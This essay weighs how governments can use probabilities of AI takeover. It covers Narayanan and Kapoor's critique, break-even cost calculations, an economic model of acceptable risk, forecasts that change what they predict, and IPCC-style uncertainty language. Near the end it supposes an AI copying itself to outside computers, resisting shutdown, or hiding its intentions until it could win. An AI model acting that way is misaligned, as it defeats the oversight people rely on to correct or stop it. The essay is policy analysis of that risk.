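A government that restricts companies to prevent an AI takeover has to explain why, so it needs more than the rough answer that would satisfy an interviewer. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no existing probability of AI catastrophe is good enough for this purpose. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they thought that policymakers were giving such figures more attention than ever and that the figures were still no more rigorous.

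### What a government has to be able to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor think a minister should ask for the evidence behind a P(doom), just as a sensible minister would if two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. They think a forecaster can justify the figure in only three ways: by counting similar cases, by calculating from a well-tested model, or by relying on judgement and asking to be trusted because of a good record.

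Car insurers use the first method. They have to choose which drivers to count, but the choice might change their estimate by only 20% or so. The risk from asteroids is harder to estimate, because nobody has seen one cause a global catastrophe. But scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how rare large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

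Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing similar exists for AI. The outcome depends on future technology and how people govern it, and no physical law connects small AI accidents to a takeover. The reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament were mostly speculation. One was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Forecasters' good records don't help either, because success at predicting elections is poor evidence of skill at predicting a takeover, and habitually exaggerating tiny risks barely changes their scores.

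The essay also has a political premise, that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This premise matters most when a policy would burden people heavily, and some much more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of guarding against a speculative danger by restricting the open release of AI models, which would hurt the companies and users who benefit from them.

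Narayanan and Kapoor write in the new preface that being quantitative about forecasts is usually good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts. They would welcome forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending, which people can check. But they worry that officials will mistake a P(doom) for the output of a validated method, or won't know how to interpret it. While heading the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

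### Which premises hold up

No P(doom) comes from a tested method, but neither do probabilities for some other risks that governments have to manage. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet an official deciding whether to arm a country at war still has to judge whether doing so would make nuclear war more likely. Refusing to state a probability wouldn't give her better evidence, and it would make her judgement harder for others to examine.

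Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a repeat of the tournament might produce different numbers. Forecasts should change with the news, so this isn't always a fault. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. But when people's estimates of extinction fall a millionfold because a survey asks for odds instead of percentages, we have good reason to distrust those estimates.

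Officials can't yet choose between long-range figures by looking at people's records on short-range questions about AI, because accuracy on the short-range questions showed no link to long-range forecasts in the tournament.

The essay is least convincing on what governments should do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could reply that people know seat belts save lives without knowing their own chance of a crash. But that knowledge comes from decades of research, whereas the effect of restricting AI development is disputed, and the essay left the argument about it for later.

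A government that rejects a safety rule because it considers takeover too unlikely is also relying on an estimate, even if it never writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a respectable moral rule, and it doesn't need a probability. But it treats the absence of rules as neutral, although a takeover would also take away the freedom of people who never agreed to the risk. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that this risk is negligible.

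Officials should therefore ask for the reasons behind any figure and shouldn't treat it as a measurement. But they shouldn't ignore the figures, because a very rough probability is sometimes enough to make a decision.

### How high the probability has to be

Suppose a safety measure costs 1% of a year's world output and removes a tenth of the risk of takeover, and that society would pay that much to lower the risk by half a percentage point. If the risk without the measure is 5%, removing a tenth of it lowers it by half a point. So the measure is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 5%.

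Suppose a policy costs 1% of output and cuts the risk of AI takeover by a tenth, and that each percentage point of risk removed is worth 2% of output. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the policy removes one point, worth 2% of output. For someone who puts it at 50%, it removes five points, worth 10%. Both should support the policy, and they don't need to settle whose estimate is right. Only people who put the risk below 5% should oppose it.

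The two come apart if the measure costs more or does less. Let c be the cost as a share of output, r the share of the risk removed, and V the value of preventing a certain takeover. Here V is 2, or two years of world output, because half a percentage point is worth 1%. The break-even credence is

p* = c / (r × V).

| Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even credence | Someone at 2% | Someone at 10% | Someone at 50% |
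|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of output | a tenth | 1% | supports | supports | supports |
| 1% | a tenth | 5% | opposes | supports | supports |
| 4% | a tenth | 20% | opposes | opposes | supports |
| 1% | a fiftieth | 25% | opposes | opposes | supports |

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If all the researchers accepted the other assumptions, a majority would support the measure in the second row, but only about a quarter would support the one in the last. A reader of Hanania's post wrote that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, because either way people should try to lower the risk by a few orders of magnitude. This is right for cheap measures like the one in the first row, but 2% and 17% lead to opposite answers in the second.

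The measure in the last row costs the same as the one in the second, and its break-even credence differs only because it works less well. Two people who both say 10% can therefore disagree about a law because they disagree about what it would achieve. V matters just as much. If society would pay ten times more to avoid a takeover, every break-even credence would be ten times lower, and the second row's would be 0.5%.

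Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value, because it would prevent all future lives. The break-even credence is then close to zero, and preventing extinction comes first however small the risk. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. This is a good objection to an unlimited V, which also gives little guidance, since a tiny chance that a measure would backfire would count for as much as a tiny chance that it would help. But the objection doesn't show that a moderate V combined with a credence of 10% leads to bad decisions.

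### Growth against extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use an economic model to work out how much risk is acceptable. A benevolent planner decides whether to build AI that does all work better than people and takes over the important decisions. Without this AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, there is a probability p that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies immediately. Otherwise, consumption grows by, say, 30% a year forever. Let W₀ be the total wellbeing in a future without such AI and W₁ the total in a future where it goes well, both discounted at 3% a year. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁.

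The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists represent with a number θ. When θ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich she is. When θ is above 1, her wellbeing can't exceed a fixed limit, however rich she becomes.

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
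| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which is in line with most estimates from people's actual choices. At that value, a planner who puts the probability at 10% and one who puts it at 50% would both refuse to build the AI. If θ is 1, only the first would build it.

The 0.28% depends heavily on how much people are assumed to consume now. The model measures consumption on a scale where 1 is the minimum a person needs to survive, and the published results fit a present level of about 47,000. If survival costs a dollar a day, each person would now be consuming about $17 million a year. At that level and a θ of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the wellbeing they could ever have, so fast growth is worth almost nothing to them. If they consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. Planners who put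 the risk at 10% or 50% would still refuse, but one who put it at 2% would go ahead.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where nobody can stop the AI from being built, and ask what share of its consumption humanity should give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. With θ at 1, their method gives a share of about 1 − e^(−20.8p).

| Risk of immediate extinction | Share of consumption worth giving up |
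|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |

In an economy that grows by 30% a year, giving up 87% would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise be, though the first years would still be very hard because the payments start before the growth does. The share changes enormously between probabilities of 0.1% and 10%, and very little between 10% and 50%. Even at 0.1% it is far above actual spending on AI safety, which Growiec and Prettner put at close to zero per cent of world consumption. But it is the price of removing the risk completely, which no real programme can promise. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a more modest estimate by the economist Chad Jones that averting catastrophic risk from AI is worth at least 1% of GDP a year.

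Growiec and Prettner compare their results with experts' beliefs, listing Christiano at about 50%. They say that such figures typically refer to extinction this century, but Christiano's 46% did not.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In all these calculations, p has to be the risk if nobody takes the measure. A published forecast usually isn't that, because it includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of takeover is 20% without regulation and 2% with it, and is 90% sure that governments will regulate. Her overall figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If a minister sees 3.8% and decides regulation is unnecessary, the risk becomes 20%. Another reader of Hanania's post made the same objection to people who cite forecasters' lack of worry as an argument against regulation, since some forecasters may be calm because they expect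 regulation.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose the government in this example will regulate only if the forecaster publishes a figure of 10% or more. Any figure she publishes will then be wrong, because the risk falls to 2% if the government regulates and is 20% if it doesn't.

If the government responded gradually to a published forecast, some figure could be correct. Suppose each percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of regulation by five points. A forecast of about 10.5% then makes regulation 53% likely, which brings the overall risk to 10.5%. But this number depends as much on how the government reacts to forecasts as on how dangerous AI is.

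Success is also hard to recognise afterwards. If the forecaster publishes 20%, the government regulates and nothing goes wrong, people may say she exaggerated. They could tell whether she did only if they knew what would have happened without the regulation.

### With the measure and without it

The forecaster can avoid these problems by publishing both of her conditional probabilities, 20% without regulation and 2% with it. Neither depends on what the government decides. The minister can also see from them how much difference the regulation would make, which is what she most needs to know and can't learn from an overall figure. Suppose three advisers each give takeover an overall probability of 10% and think the government is as likely as not to adopt a certain law.

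| Adviser | Risk with the law | Risk without it | Overall risk | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 15% | 10% | removes 10 points |
| Second | 10% | 10% | 10% | none |
| Third | 15% | 5% | 10% | adds 10 points |

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the third adviser about restrictions on AI development, while their opponents mostly agree with the first. The two sides would still disagree about these restrictions even if they gave the same P(doom).

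A forecast of takeover risk conditional on a law passing can mislead if the government is more likely to pass the law when things are going badly. Suppose the coming years are equally likely to be alarming or calm. In alarming years the law has an 80% chance of passing and lowers the risk from 30% to 20%. In calm years it has a 20% chance of passing and lowers the risk from 4% to 2%. The law helps in both cases. But the probability of takeover is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4% if the law passes and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4% = 9.2% if it doesn't. The law looks harmful because it is more likely to pass in alarming years. A minister should therefore ask what would happen if she passed the law for reasons unrelated to any new danger.

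Another reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* shared Christiano's doubt that AI development without precautions is a realistic possibility. We can ask how often an asteroid would hit the Earth if nobody tried to divert it, or estimate emissions if nobody tried to reduce them for the climate's sake. The reader saw no such baseline for AI and concluded that probabilities are useless here. But the minister only has to compare the future with her law to the future without it, and both include whatever safety work companies would do without the law.

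A pair of conditional probabilities is no easier to check than a single figure, since only one of the two conditions will come true. But people who disagree about the size of the risk may agree about the share of it that a law would remove. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% could both think that independent inspections of AI companies would remove a tenth of it. The minister could then multiply that share by whatever probability of takeover she finds reasonable.

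### How official reports state uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the probability of an event separate from the quality of the evidence for it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. The likelihood scale attaches phrases to probabilities, such as "about as likely as not" for 33% to 66%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. Under this guidance, when there is little evidence and little agreement, writers should use neither scale. They should instead say that the evidence is limited and the agreement low, and explain what the outcome depends on.

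Under the rules, writers should also not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A writer who followed them could say "about a half" only if she had an estimate near the middle of the scale and high confidence in it. For AI takeover, she would probably have to report limited evidence and low agreement, and give no number. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members of a writing team write down their own assessments before discussing them, which would also help AI forecasters avoid counting the same evidence twice.

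According to *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three of the panel's later special reports, critics complained that writers had applied the system inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales were unclear. The panel still hadn't updated the system when the study came out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, takes a similar approach without the formal scales. Its main findings on loss of control give no probability. They describe "a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous" and say that managing it could still require substantial advance preparation. The report traces the experts' disagreement to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. A minister can learn more from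 these questions than from an average of the experts' figures, because each suggests something she could investigate or regulate. But she can't compare an "unusually ambiguous" likelihood with a break-even credence of 5%, since the phrase could describe a risk of 0.01% or of 50%. To decide whether an expensive measure is worthwhile, she will have to assume a probability herself, perhaps without noticing.

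Verbal ratings can mislead as well. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives the evidence from tests of AI systems a rating of "weak plausibility". The paper explains that this reflects the immaturity of the tests and isn't a judgement that the risk is low, but many readers would take it that way. An official report could prevent this confusion by rating the evidence, as the climate panel does, and also giving the range of informed estimates and the event they refer to.

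### Deciding without an agreed number

A range like Clara's 10% to 90% is enough to support the measure that breaks even at 5%, but not to decide whether to adopt the one that breaks even at 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit many different estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better reporting of AI accidents might be an example. Governments should adopt such policies first, since almost nobody has a reason to object. But a reader pointed out that a policy should also be good if the risk is high, and these may not be good enough. If accident reporting removes a fiftieth of the risk, someone who puts the risk at 50% will still put it at 49%. A government that adopts only policies that would be worthwhile at zero risk will make the same choices as if it were certain there was no danger.

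Governments can also agree in advance on what they will do if a particular event happens. Suppose an official puts the probability of AI takeover at 2%, so she rejects the measure that breaks even at 5%. She sees a 10% chance that an AI system will be caught copying itself to outside computers and resisting shutdown, which would raise her estimate of takeover to 12%. She can consistently refuse the measure today and promise to adopt it if this happens. A colleague who puts the probability of takeover at 10% would rather adopt the measure now, but he should prefer her promise to a plain refusal.

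People must be able to recognise the triggering event, and it must matter for policy. When Narayanan and Kapoor first published their essay, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast but thought it had little importance for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The trigger must also come early enough. If an AI system could hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win, acting only after the first serious attack might be too late. People who worry about this will want the trigger to be a capability shown in tests, while sceptics will want to wait until an AI system has done some harm.
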